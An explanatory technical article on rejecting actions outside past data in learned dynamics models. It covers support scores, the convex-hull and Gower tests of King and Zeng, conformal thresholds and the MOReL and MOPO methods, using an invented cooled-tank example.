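# Rejecting actions outside past data in learned dynamics models: how the safeguard works and where it fails

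## Learned dynamics models and the rule of staying inside past data

A learned dynamics model is a computer model that predicts a system's next state from its present state and a proposed action. It might predict how a reactor will respond to a valve position, a car to a steering command, or a patient to a dose. Engineers fit the model to records of past operation instead of deriving it from physical laws. Control software can then use the model to compare many actions before trying any of them on the real system.

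A learned dynamics model's predictions are unreliable for actions its data does not cover. A model trained on years of gentle driving will still predict the result of a hard swerve at full speed, with no indication of how little evidence supports the prediction. A common safeguard is therefore to reject any action outside past data. This does not settle whether an action is safe, because the data can include harmful actions, and the check can miss an action it should stop or reject a good one merely because nobody has tried it.

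### How a planner uses the model

A learned dynamics model estimates the real system's transition rule, T(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which is the probability of each next state *s′* given the current state *s* and action *a*.

A planner is a program that searches for a good action. It proposes candidate action sequences and uses the model to compute a rollout for each one. In a rollout, the model predicts the state after the first action, then uses that predicted state and the second action to predict the next state, and so on for as many steps as the planner looks ahead. The planner scores each rollout against an objective, such as output minus energy cost, and picks the sequence with the best score. Usually the real system carries out only the first action of that sequence, then the planner observes the new state and starts over.

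Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey the safety of these models in *Towards Safe World Models* and define them more generally. Under their definition, a model condenses the history of observations into an internal state, then predicts the next internal state, rewards and safety costs. They caution that the internal state is a learned summary and may differ from the physical state. Two histories can look alike for predicting reward but differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from a dangerous one.

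Searching over a model's predictions introduces a bias even when the model is right on average. Let J(a) be the true value of a candidate and e(a) the model's error, so that the planner sees

Ĵ(a) = J(a) + e(a).

The planner picks the candidate with the largest Ĵ. A candidate can rank first because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and the search cannot tell these apart. Suppose a hundred candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. On average, the winner's predicted value will exceed its true value by about two and a half standard deviations of the error. Searching more candidates increases this gap.

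Real errors also tend to be larger where records are sparse. The most overoptimistic predictions therefore tend to occur there, and an unconstrained planner drifts towards the actions with the least evidence behind them. An ordinary accuracy test can miss this entirely, since its test cases usually come from the same records and not from the actions the planner would choose. Wang and colleagues also describe how optimisation tends to favour outcomes that the model predicts too optimistically, and add that errors can accumulate over a rollout. In their hypothetical example, a robot is near a hidden obstacle, but its internal state loses the obstacle's position. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop.

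### An invented example: the cooled tank

Take a tank of liquid that needs cooling and a valve that admits the coolant. Tank, log and numbers are all invented. The plant's log holds 10,000 hourly records, each with two entries: the temperature, which ranges from 60 to 80 °C, and the valve opening in percent. The operators had a habit. They kept the valve near

30 + 2 × (temperature − 60)

percent open, and stayed within 5 points of that figure. The hotter the tank, the wider the valve.

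In 200 of the hours, the records differ from the usual habit and form a separate cluster at about 70 °C and 30% open, well below the opening the operators normally chose at that temperature. The log has no column for the reason.

A dynamics model for this tank takes the current temperature and a proposed valve opening and predicts the temperature an hour later. A planner can query it with any opening, including ones no operator has used.

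### Support, data envelope and support check

The behaviour policy is the way of choosing actions, whether human or automatic, that produced the records. In the tank it consists of the operators' habit plus whatever went on during the 200 odd hours. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out the standard notation, in which the records are a fixed set of transitions (state, action, next state, reward). The actions come from the behaviour policy π_β(a | s), and the states come from a distribution d_β(s) that the policy brings about. The operators' choices therefore determined which temperatures the tank reached as well as which valve openings appear in the log.

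The support is the set of state-action pairs that this process produces with non-zero probability:

support = { (s, a) : d_β(s) · π_β(a | s) > 0 }

For continuous quantities such as temperature, probability here means probability density. Whether an action is inside past data depends on the state and action together. If a valve was often opened wide when the tank was hot but never when it was cool, then opening it wide in a cool tank is outside the data, even though cool temperatures and wide openings each appear there.

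Support is also a property of the process that produced the log, which nobody can observe directly. A pair that the operators would choose once in five years lies inside the support even if the log does not contain it. Engineers therefore approximate the support with a boundary around the recorded data, called the data envelope. A support check computes a support score for each proposed pair, which is meant to grow with distance from the data, and rejects the pair if the score exceeds a threshold. The plant then uses a fallback, such as a return to the operators' usual setting.

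The envelope only approximates the support, so the check can make two kinds of error. It can reject a pair that lies inside the support (a false alarm) or accept one that lies outside it (a missed detection).

### Supported and safe are different questions

Even a check that never made either error could pass harmful actions, because it tests whether the records support an action, not whether the action is safe. The definition of support above doesn't include the next state, the reward, or any measure of harm. If every recorded valve setting had ruined the batch, the support would be the same, and the check would pass the same actions.

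The two questions give four combinations. The table assumes a check that judges support perfectly.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | A routine setting with harmless results. The check accepts it, rightly. | A setting that operators used and that did damage. The check accepts it all the same. |
| **Unsupported** | A setting that nobody tried and that would work well. The check rejects it, and the benefit is lost. | A setting that nobody tried and that would overheat the tank. The check rejects it, rightly. |

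The problems are in the top right and bottom left cells, where the answers disagree. The check allows actions that are supported but unsafe, which can cause harm. It also rejects actions that are safe but unsupported. This usually means only a missed improvement, but the consequences can be much worse in an emergency, when the familiar settings are the ones that fail.

There is still a decent argument for using the rule as a rough guide to safety. Competent operators avoid dangerous settings, so a log of their work should contain mostly safe ones, and an action that resembles those in the log is more likely to be safe. But this argument assumes that the behaviour policy was cautious, which the check does not test.

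### Where the rule is already standard practice

Chemical regulators have had a version of this rule since November 2004, when the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for judging (quantitative) structure-activity relationship models, or (Q)SARs. These models predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. They face the same extrapolation problem as learned dynamics models, although they don't predict how a state changes over time or in response to actions. The third principle in the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) is "a defined domain of applicability". The accompanying note explains that (Q)SARs are reductionist models, reliable only for certain structures, physicochemical properties and mechanisms of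 action.

In the guidance document that followed, the OECD (2007) defined the applicability domain as the region of chemical structures and responses in which a model predicts "with a given reliability". It illustrates this with a line fitted to the narcotic effect of five alcohols (ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol) against their molecular weight. Pentanol is inside the domain because it belongs to the same chemical series and its weight falls between two of the others. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both are outside. The guidance also reports a series of aldehydes in which the relationship that held for shorter molecules breaks down above ten carbon atoms, because the mechanism of toxicity changes.

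The explicit rejection rule came later, in the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023). An assessor who finds a substance clearly outside the domain should not consider the prediction further without a valid justification, such as when an experimental test is technically impossible and the regulator still needs a number. For substances near the boundary, the assessor relies on a separate review of the prediction's reliability. This rule is much less strict than a fixed threshold in a control loop, and it requires a human assessor with time to think. The framework's second edition (2024) adds a reporting format for results that rest on several predictions.

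Chemists also distinguish between whether a prediction is reliable and whether the substance is safe. The OECD's 2007 guidance warns against assuming that every prediction inside a model's applicability domain is reliable, because a substance can act by a mechanism that the model does not capture. For instance, simple esters act as narcotics in aquatic organisms, but a halogen atom at one particular position next to the ester group makes the molecule react with the organism's large molecules, which drastically increases its toxicity. Nor does being inside the applicability domain mean that a substance is harmless, since a model can reliably predict that it is lethal.

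In offline reinforcement learning, the rule takes a form closer to the tank example. The field trains a policy, or way of choosing actions, from a fixed set of records, without trying actions on the real system. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes the task as answering "what if" questions, because the new policy must act differently from the recorded behaviour to improve on it. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the critical design decision is how far the policy may depart from the records. The options range from pure imitation of the recorded behaviour to unrestrained optimisation.

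*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that unrestrained policies can fail catastrophically once they reach states outside the data, where their value estimates are badly off, while policies that imitate the data often cannot outperform whoever produced it. Most methods therefore fall between these two extremes. Some restrict the policy to actions like those in the data, and others are pessimistic, treating actions with little support in the data as if they led to bad outcomes.

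The phrase "stay near the data" can mean staying close to the behaviour policy or only staying inside its support. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that if the recorded behaviour was poor and the good actions were rare, a closeness rule can trap the new policy in common but bad actions. The paper instead constrains the policy to the support and lets it choose freely within it. In the tank, a closeness rule would pull the planner towards the operators' habit, whereas a pure support rule would also allow the actions recorded in the cluster of 200 hours. Whether that is desirable depends on what happened in those hours, which support does not measure.

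In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published related guidance for operators of physical equipment, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that run facilities such as plants and dams. The agencies list as a known risk that a model loses accuracy when its inputs differ from its training data. They advise operators to establish safe operating bounds and set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems. These recommendations are voluntary, and none is called a support check. The guidance rightly treats unfamiliar data and unsafe behaviour as separate things to monitor.

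Aviation guidance comes closer to the rule of staying inside past data. It centres on the operational design domain (ODD), a formal statement of the conditions in which a system may operate. Current guidelines from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of that domain, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). In response to the EU's AI Act, an EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment sets out more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. On a conference poster, Torens and Gupta (2025) of the German Aerospace Center summarise the certification guidance as requiring supervision of environmental conditions during operation, with a check that they match the training distribution.

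Torens and Gupta (2025) go further in their abstract for the same symposium, writing that a machine-learning function should run only when it is safe to use, which for such systems means that operating conditions match those in the training data. Equating safety with familiar conditions is defensible for the vision tasks they have in mind, which support a landing, because the main danger is misreading the scene, and misreadings are less likely in familiar scenes. This reasoning does not apply to a planner that chooses actions, because a familiar valve setting can ruin a tank even when the model predicts that result correctly.

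## How the edge of the data is measured

A support check needs a number for how far a proposed pair lies from the records, and a reason to distrust the model when that number is large. The reason comes from a short proof in political science. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2006) studied "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996. A fitted model gives an answer and a confidence interval for any such question, but the interval is valid only if the model is correct at that point. King and Zeng asked how far apart two models' answers could be if both models fit the records about equally well.

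### A bound on how much two models can disagree

Call the models g₁ and g₂. Let x be the pair in question and x₀ the centre of the data, or of a large group of records near x. The proof needs two assumptions. The models must give about the same answer at x₀, and neither can be arbitrarily steep: moving the input by some distance changes the output of g₁ by at most L₁ times that distance, and the output of g₂ by at most L₂ times that distance. Mathematicians call this the Lipschitz condition. It excludes sudden jumps but allows most of the formulas that social scientists fit. The proof then takes four lines:

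1. Adding and subtracting the values at x₀ gives g₁(x) − g₂(x) = [g₁(x) − g₁(x₀)] − [g₂(x) − g₂(x₀)] + [g₁(x₀) − g₂(x₀)].
2. The size of the left-hand side is therefore at most the sum of the sizes of the three brackets.
3. The Lipschitz condition limits the first bracket to L₁‖x − x₀‖ and the second to L₂‖x − x₀‖.
4. The third bracket is close to zero, because the models agree at x₀. So ‖g₁(x) − g₂(x)‖ is at most about (L₁ + L₂)‖x − x₀‖.

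Two models of the cooled tank might make the same prediction at 80 °C with the valve 70% open, the middle of the range operators usually choose at that temperature. If each model's predicted temperature changes by at most 0.2 °C per percentage point of valve opening, their predictions at 80 °C and 30% open, 40 points away, can differ by up to (0.2 + 0.2) × 40 = 16 °C.

This is an upper bound on how much the records allow the two models to disagree, and it doesn't measure their error. The models could agree perfectly at 30% and both be right, or both be wrong, for instance because both are straight lines and the real coolant flow isn't. The bound also depends on L₁ and L₂, which describe the models rather than the tank. It does justify ordering pairs by their distance from the data, because the further away a pair is, the more its prediction can depend on choices that the data did not settle.

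### The convex hull and the Gower distance

King and Zeng offered two practical tests. The first uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the records. With one variable, the hull is the interval from the lowest value to the highest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Answering a question inside the hull requires interpolation, while answering one outside it requires extrapolation.

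Statisticians had long known this definition but had rarely applied it to more than a couple of variables, because the number of faces on the hull can grow like n^(d/2) for n records and d variables. King and Zeng tested whether a point lies inside the hull without constructing it. A point x is inside exactly when it is a weighted average of the records, meaning that there are nonnegative weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to one and satisfy Σ wᵢxᵢ = x. Standard linear programming software can determine whether such weights exist, and King and Zeng reported answers in seconds even with very many variables.

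The second test measures distance. For each record it takes the difference from x in every variable, divides by that variable's range in the data, and averages:

G(x, xᵢ) = (1/d) Σⱼ |xⱼ − xᵢⱼ| / rⱼ

This is a form of the Gower distance, and a value of 0.3 means that going from one point to the other takes you 30% of the way across the data. As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng count a record as near x if its distance is below the data's "geometric variability", roughly the average distance between all pairs of records. The share of records near x then indicates how much evidence bears on the question.

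Both tests were applied to a widely used dataset on state failure, with 5,814 country-years. Switching every full democracy to an autocracy, and every autocracy to a full democracy, put only 28.4% of the cases inside the hull. About 53% of the democracies switched to autocracies were inside, compared with 17.6% of the autocracies switched to democracies. On average, only 2.4% of the data lay near a case in the second group. Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside the hull, but Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside because other autocracies had resembled Poland in the measured respects.

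King and Zeng acknowledge two weaknesses of the hull. A single stray record can stretch it, so they assume that the analyst has already removed outliers. It can also contain empty regions, so they recommend the distance measure as a complement. They call the hull conservative because, as records accumulate, it comes to equal or contain the support. For a planner it is the opposite of conservative, because wherever the hull extends beyond the support, the check accepts pairs that the behaviour policy never produces.

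### The dispute over the hull test

In *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* (2008), Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides argued that the hull test is "too conservative". In Monte Carlo simulations, they drew data from known distributions and randomly assigned cases to treatment and control. Both groups therefore came from the same population, so any comparison between them was, by their standard, on the support. The hull test still classified many of these comparisons as extrapolation, and it classified more of them that way as the sample shrank or the number of variables grew.

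King and Zeng (2009) replied in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that this standard depends on a population nobody observes. If the recorded values are 0, 1 and 3 and an analyst assumes a Poisson distribution, which covers every non-negative whole number, then a question about the value 200 falls within the support. With the normal distributions in the simulations, the support is the entire real line, so no question could fall outside it.

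They also reran the simulation and measured the average distance from each point to its nearest match in the other group. That distance grew under the same conditions where the hull test flagged more cases. Ten variables, each divided into ten bins, make 10¹⁰ cells, so a thousand records leave nearly all of them empty.

Both sides are partly right because they measure different things. Support, as defined for the tank, refers to the population, so Sambanis and Michaelides found false alarms. But a dynamics model learns from records, and King and Zeng showed that the flagged cases had few records nearby. Their rerun measured distance, not prediction error, so it doesn't show that a model would have been wrong in those cases. King and Zeng concede that the hull can be too conservative for someone who knows the population and the form of the model, but few people who need a learned dynamics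 model know both.

### Other support scores and what they cost

In what follows, x stands for a state-action pair written as a list of d numbers, and n is the number of records.

The check that requires the least computation uses a range for each variable. It accepts x if every entry lies between the lowest and highest recorded values of that variable. This takes two stored numbers and two comparisons per variable, but it doesn't account for relations between variables. The hull test accounts for some of them, but it requires solving a linear program with n weights for each proposed action. An analyst with four questions can do this easily, but it is hard for a planner that has to check thousands of candidate actions per second.

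The Mahalanobis distance summarises the records by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which holds the spread of each variable and the correlations between them:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between a query x and the mean of the data, allowing for correlation. Once the covariance matrix has been inverted, each query takes about d² multiplications, where d is the number of dimensions of x, regardless of how many records there are. However, the data envelope is always an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in more dimensions, whatever shape the records have.

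A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about shape. It is the distance from x to the k-th closest record,

rₖ(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

where x₍ₖ₎ is that record. Using the tenth closest instead of the first prevents one stray record from vouching for a whole neighbourhood. The method has to keep all the records, and a plain search computes n distances for every query, although an index can speed this up considerably when there are few variables. The engineer also has to decide how to scale the variables, since a distance that mixes degrees with percentage points means nothing until someone has chosen an exchange rate.

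A density model learns a function p̂(x) that is high where records are common, and the support score is −log p̂(x). If the model is a neural network, training takes much more computation than a query, which usually needs one pass through the network, or several for models that transform the data in steps.

The last score does not look at distance at all. Engineers train M dynamics models on the same records, varying the random starting weights or the sample of records, and measure how much the predictions f₁(x), …, f_M(x) spread around their average f̄(x):

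u(x) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖fₘ(x) − f̄(x)‖²

Ensemble disagreement is how much the predictions of M trained models differ. It resembles King and Zeng's argument, but it compares only a handful of models, whereas their bound covers every pair of models that meets its conditions. Training and querying the ensemble takes about M times as much computation as a single model. Disagreement may be low because the models share a mistake.

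*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) names all three of the more flexible scores as common choices for robots that plan with learned dynamics models: nearest-neighbour distance, ensemble disagreement and a density-type score called flow matching. For these robots, distances are usually measured between the model's compressed internal states rather than between raw camera images, so the quality of the score depends on the quality of the compression.

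### The scores applied to the tank

Two pairs of temperature and valve opening that the operators never used show how the scores differ. One is 80 °C with the valve 30% open, which gives a hot tank very little coolant. The other is 70 °C with the valve 38% open, which falls between the operators' usual range at 70 °C (45% to 55%) and the cluster of 200 unusual hours at about 30%.

The table assumes that the 9,800 ordinary records are spread evenly over the operators' band and treats the cluster as a single point. For the nearest-neighbour column, each variable is divided by its range (20 °C for temperature and 50 points for the valve).

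| Pair | Ranges | Convex hull | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to tenth-nearest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C, 30% | inside | outside | 10 | 0.50 |
| 70 °C, 38% | inside | inside | 2.9 | 0.11 |
| 70 °C, 30% (the 200 hours) | inside | inside | 4.9 | close to 0 |
| Ordinary records | inside | inside | at most 2.2 | typically 0.01 |

The pair of 80 °C and a 30% opening passes the range test because the log contains both values, though never together. The hull test rejects it because the lowest opening inside the hull at 80 °C is 65%.

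The pair at 70 °C and 38% passes the hull test because it lies on the straight line between the cluster and the band, even though nobody has ever run the tank there. Its tenth-nearest record is more than ten times as far away as an ordinary record's typically is, so a tight nearest-neighbour threshold rejects it, but a loose one does not. With this log's geometric variability of about 0.3, King and Zeng's rule of thumb is so loose that it counts roughly two thirds of all the records as near the empty gap.

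In the Mahalanobis column, the empty gap scores 2.9 and the cluster, where the log has 200 records, scores 4.9, so no threshold accepts the cluster and rejects the gap. The method fits a single ellipse to the data, and the distance grows steadily as the valve moves away from the middle of the band, even when it reaches a second group of records.

### Choosing the threshold

An engineer still has to decide how large a score is too large. A common method is conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from records kept out of the fitting. Suppose there are n of these calibration records and the engineer wants the check to accept a share c of supported pairs. The engineer computes the score of each calibration record, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes as threshold the one ranked

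⌈(n + 1) × c⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 199 calibration scores and 95% coverage, (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th score.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. When a new pair from the same source is added to the 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places, provided the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. The new score therefore has a 95% chance of falling in the first 190 places, where the check accepts it. The argument requires no assumption about the shape of the data or the quality of the score, but it does require enough records. With only 18 calibration scores, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th, which doesn't exist. Yu and colleagues then set the threshold to infinity, so the check accepts everything.

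*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses the same rule to set the threshold of a safety filter for learned dynamics models. The method has become popular because it turns an arbitrary number, such as a distance in a network's internal space, into a false-alarm rate that an operator can understand. At 95% coverage, a tank with one control decision an hour would average at most about 1.2 false alarms a day, as long as the decisions resemble those in the log.

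The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 199 independent scores and no ties, the threshold's true acceptance rate varies across calibration sets around a mean of 95%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) derives an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate for the particular calibration set being used, and finds that such stronger guarantees sometimes make the test worse at detecting outliers.

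The 95% target is also an average over supported pairs, which matters more. The 200 unusual hours are only 2% of the tank's log, so a check could reject all of them, accept nearly everything else, and still meet the target. The Mahalanobis distance would cause this, because it gives those hours the highest scores of any recorded pairs. Rare operating conditions, including emergencies, are the easiest to reject without missing the target.

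The method gives no guarantee about missed detections. If an engineer replaced the support score with a random number unrelated to the proposed pair, the conformal threshold would still accept the guaranteed 95% of supported pairs, but it would also accept 95% of unsupported pairs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) makes the general point that the score function determines how well the method flags outliers.

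The guarantee for supported pairs can also fail when a planner chooses the actions. The calibration records come from the behaviour policy, but the planner's actions determine which states it reaches. Yu and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the planner's rollouts, and that calibration alone doesn't ensure detection or physical safety.

### When every new point lies outside the hull

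The hull test works for the tank's two variables but stops working for a camera image, which has thousands. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to one if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is below it. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion records. Because the theorem describes a limit, the exact figure matters less than the threshold's exponential growth with d.

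Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also points out, so a new point has little chance of being surrounded by old ones. The outer 5% of a disc's radius holds about 10% of its area, while in a hundred dimensions the same outer shell holds over 99% of the volume.

Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but this doesn't necessarily make them easier to enclose. Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial data that depended on a single hidden variable but followed a bent path through many dimensions, and found them no easier to enclose. The difficulty depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a curve can bend through every dimension. Readings from thirty sensors that respond to one underlying temperature, each along its own curve,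 can therefore be as hard to enclose as readings from thirty independent sensors.

Compressing the images did not make the hull a useful test either. The team took the 512-number internal representation of a trained image network and kept a random selection of those numbers. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million training photographs, 90% of the test images fell inside the training hull when the team kept 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Five months later, *Over-parameterization* (2022) reported that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space.

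King and Zeng had rejected the claim that a point is always very unlikely to be inside the hull, arguing that data can have any structure. The two positions are compatible because their datasets had only a handful of variables, and a hull test can be informative there. On images, it would reject nearly every ordinary input. A nearest-neighbour score works better because an engineer can raise the threshold until ordinary new inputs pass. But if ordinary inputs are all far from any record, the threshold has to be high, and unsupported inputs at a similar distance also pass.

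Balestriero and colleagues also concluded that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of failure, since image models perform well on test images that lie outside it. This is a fair objection to the hull as a measure, but a weaker argument for letting a planner extrapolate, because the test images came from the same source as the training images, while a planner's actions come from a different source than the actions in the training data.

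In the more recent *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) address real shifts. They observe that standard guarantees bound the error on new data by the error on familiar data plus a term that, like King and Zeng's bound, grows with the distance between the two. That term does not shrink as records accumulate, so for a large shift the guarantee is almost uninformative. In their experiments, however, the error outside the training range did shrink with more training samples, although more slowly than inside it. The experiments included learning a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and learning to solve the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

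They attribute this to smoothness. They consider holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that a power series describes them around every point, and assume that each further variable affects the function less than the one before. For such functions, they prove that the error falls as a power of the number of samples, even if every test point lies outside the region of the training data. How far outside the test points can lie depends on how smooth the function is.

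So judging by distance alone can be much too pessimistic. But someone has to know that the system is this smooth, and records from inside the envelope can't establish what happens outside it. For example, if a tank's coolant boils above some temperature, the tank's behaviour changes abruptly at that point, and data recorded at lower temperatures wouldn't show it.

### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

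Density models have a separate difficulty, which appears even with one variable and unlimited data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, examine the rule that flags a point when its probability density falls below a threshold. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when the units stretch. If z = f(x) is another way of recording the same quantity, then in one dimension

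p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

and with several variables the Jacobian determinant, which measures the local change in volume, takes the place of the slope f′.

Suppose coolant flow grows with the square of the valve opening, so that flow = opening²/100 in some unit. One pair has an opening of 30% and a density of 1, and a second has an opening of 70% and a density of 2. If the plant logs flow instead of valve opening, each density is divided by the slope of the flow curve, which is 0.6 at 30% and 1.4 at 70%. The densities become 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 and 2/1.4 ≈ 1.43, so their order is reversed. A threshold of 1.5 therefore rejects the first pair if the log records valve opening and the second if it records flow, even though the tank is the same.

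Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density equal to that score at every point. With two or more variables, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution the same. They also built an image of mostly black pixels and a few white ones. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as unusual, but a perfect density model flags a particular shade of dark grey.

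The definition of support does not have this problem, because a smooth invertible change of coordinates cannot turn a density of zero into a positive one. The problem arises when the threshold is above zero, as it must be in every practical density check, since trained density models usually give some probability to everything. Distances have a similar weakness, because recording flow instead of opening would change which records are nearest. A change of units does not affect the hull test or the Mahalanobis distance, but a nonlinear change, such as the one from opening to flow, can alter their results. The range test gives the same answer under either change.

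Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing the data's density by a background density that describes where anomalies would come from. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, but the engineer has to specify the background. For the tank, it might be the distribution of openings that an unconstrained planner would propose.

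## What rejection does inside a planner and what it guarantees

A planner compares actions by their predicted outcomes, so a rejected action needs one too. The usual solution is to build the support check into the dynamics model, so that every state-action pair that fails the check leads to a bad outcome. *MOReL* (Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning), by Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), introduced the hard form of this rule.

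### How MOReL rejects an action

MOReL turns the records into a policy in four steps:

1. It fits a dynamics model T̂ to the records, as an estimate of the real transition rule T.
2. It marks each state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if there is a guarantee that T̂ and T differ there by at most α in total variation distance. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two rules give to any event, so it runs from 0 to 1.
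3. It adds an artificial state called HALT to the model. Every unknown pair leads to HALT, no action leads out of it, and every step spent there earns a reward of −κ.
4. It runs an ordinary planner on the altered model.

"Known" and "supported" differ slightly in meaning. A pair with no matching record can be known if the model generalises reliably to it. A pair without the guarantee is unknown, even if the model's prediction there happens to be right.

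The value of HALT depends on the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward t steps ahead counts 0.99ᵗ times as much as one now, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If every reward is between −1 and 1, every policy's value is between −100 and 100. With κ = 1, HALT has the lowest possible value, −100.

Even so, the planner can choose a policy that risks HALT. If a policy with a value of 80 has a 1% chance of entering HALT immediately, its value drops by only 1.8, and the planner will accept that loss if the policy gains more elsewhere. HALT exists only inside the model. On the real system, a disturbance can carry the trained policy into an unknown pair, and stopping it there requires a separate run-time check.

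### Subtracting a penalty instead

MOPO, a method from the same year, lets the rollout continue through doubtful pairs but lowers their reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u is an uncertainty score and λ is its weight. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023), MOPO trains several models that each predict a normal distribution over next states, and u is the size of the largest covariance matrix among them, which is the widest spread any of the models predicts.

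The cooled tank shows how the two rules differ. Suppose the tank stays at 80 °C with the usual valve opening of 70%, which gives a reward of 0.8 an hour. With the discount factor above, this policy is worth 80. An opening of 30% saves coolant, and the model wrongly predicts that the temperature would hold. It therefore predicts a reward of 0.9 an hour, or 90 in total, so an unprotected planner chooses 30%.

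Under MOReL's rule, the pair of 80 °C and 30% is unknown. The planner computes a reward of 0.9 for the first hour and −1 for every hour after it, for a discounted total of 0.9 − 0.99 × 100 = −98.1, so it keeps the usual setting. Under MOPO's rule, the value of the 30% policy is (0.9 − λu)/0.01 = 90 − 100λu, which is below the usual setting's value of 80 only if λu is greater than 0.1. If u is 0.05, λ has to exceed 2. With λ = 1, the policy's estimated value is still 85, so the planner chooses it and overheats the tank.

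A soft penalty only works if it outweighs the gain that the model predicts, and that prediction may itself be the error. Its advantage is that it doesn't need a sharp boundary, so the planner can still choose a slightly doubtful state-action pair with a large benefit, whereas MOReL treats every pair beyond the threshold alike. But MOPO's score also rises where the system itself is noisy, however many records there are.

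Benchmark scores don't show which rule is better. On D4RL, a public collection of records from simulated robots, Kidambi and colleagues (2020) listed an average score of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO over twelve datasets, where 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert one. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) listed 70.3 for MOPO on twelve tasks of the same kinds. The two MOPO scores are further apart than the 2020 scores for MOReL and MOPO.

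### What MOReL's theorem guarantees

Write J(π) for the true value of a policy π, which is its expected discounted reward on the real system, and Jₚ(π) for its value in the model with HALT. R is the largest possible size of a reward, and κ is set equal to R. The model also has to estimate which states the system starts in, and d₀ is the total variation distance between the estimated and the true starting distributions. Finally, H is the step at which the policy first meets an unknown pair on the real system, or infinity if it never does. MOReL's Theorem 1 gives two inequalities that hold for every policy:

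Jₚ(π) ≤ J(π) + [2R/(1 − γ)] · d₀ + [2γR/(1 − γ)²] · α

Jₚ(π) ≥ J(π) − [2R/(1 − γ)] · d₀ − [2γR/(1 − γ)²] · α − [2R/(1 − γ)] · E[γᴴ]

The first inequality limits how far the pessimistic model can overstate a policy's true value. This protects against the planner's tendency to pick overoptimistic predictions. HALT cannot cause an overstatement because no real outcome is worse, so any overstatement must come from errors on known pairs or in the starting state.

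The α term comes from running the same policy in the learned model and in a copy that uses the true transitions on known pairs. The two runs can be matched so that they diverge with probability at most α at each step. The probability that they have diverged by step t is then at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, which is no more than αt. Once they diverge, their rewards can differ by up to 2R per step. Summing 2R · αt · γᵗ over all steps gives 2γRα/(1 − γ)².

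The square in the denominator makes this term very large. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, it equals 19,800 × α, so an α of 0.001 contributes 19.8 and an α of 0.01 contributes 198. Since all values lie between −100 and 100, a possible overstatement of 198 rules out almost nothing. Part of this is due to rounding in the proof, and keeping 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ instead of αt lowers 198 to 99.5, still half of the range. Over a long horizon, the theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee, even for a model that is wrong by at most one percentage point about every known pair.

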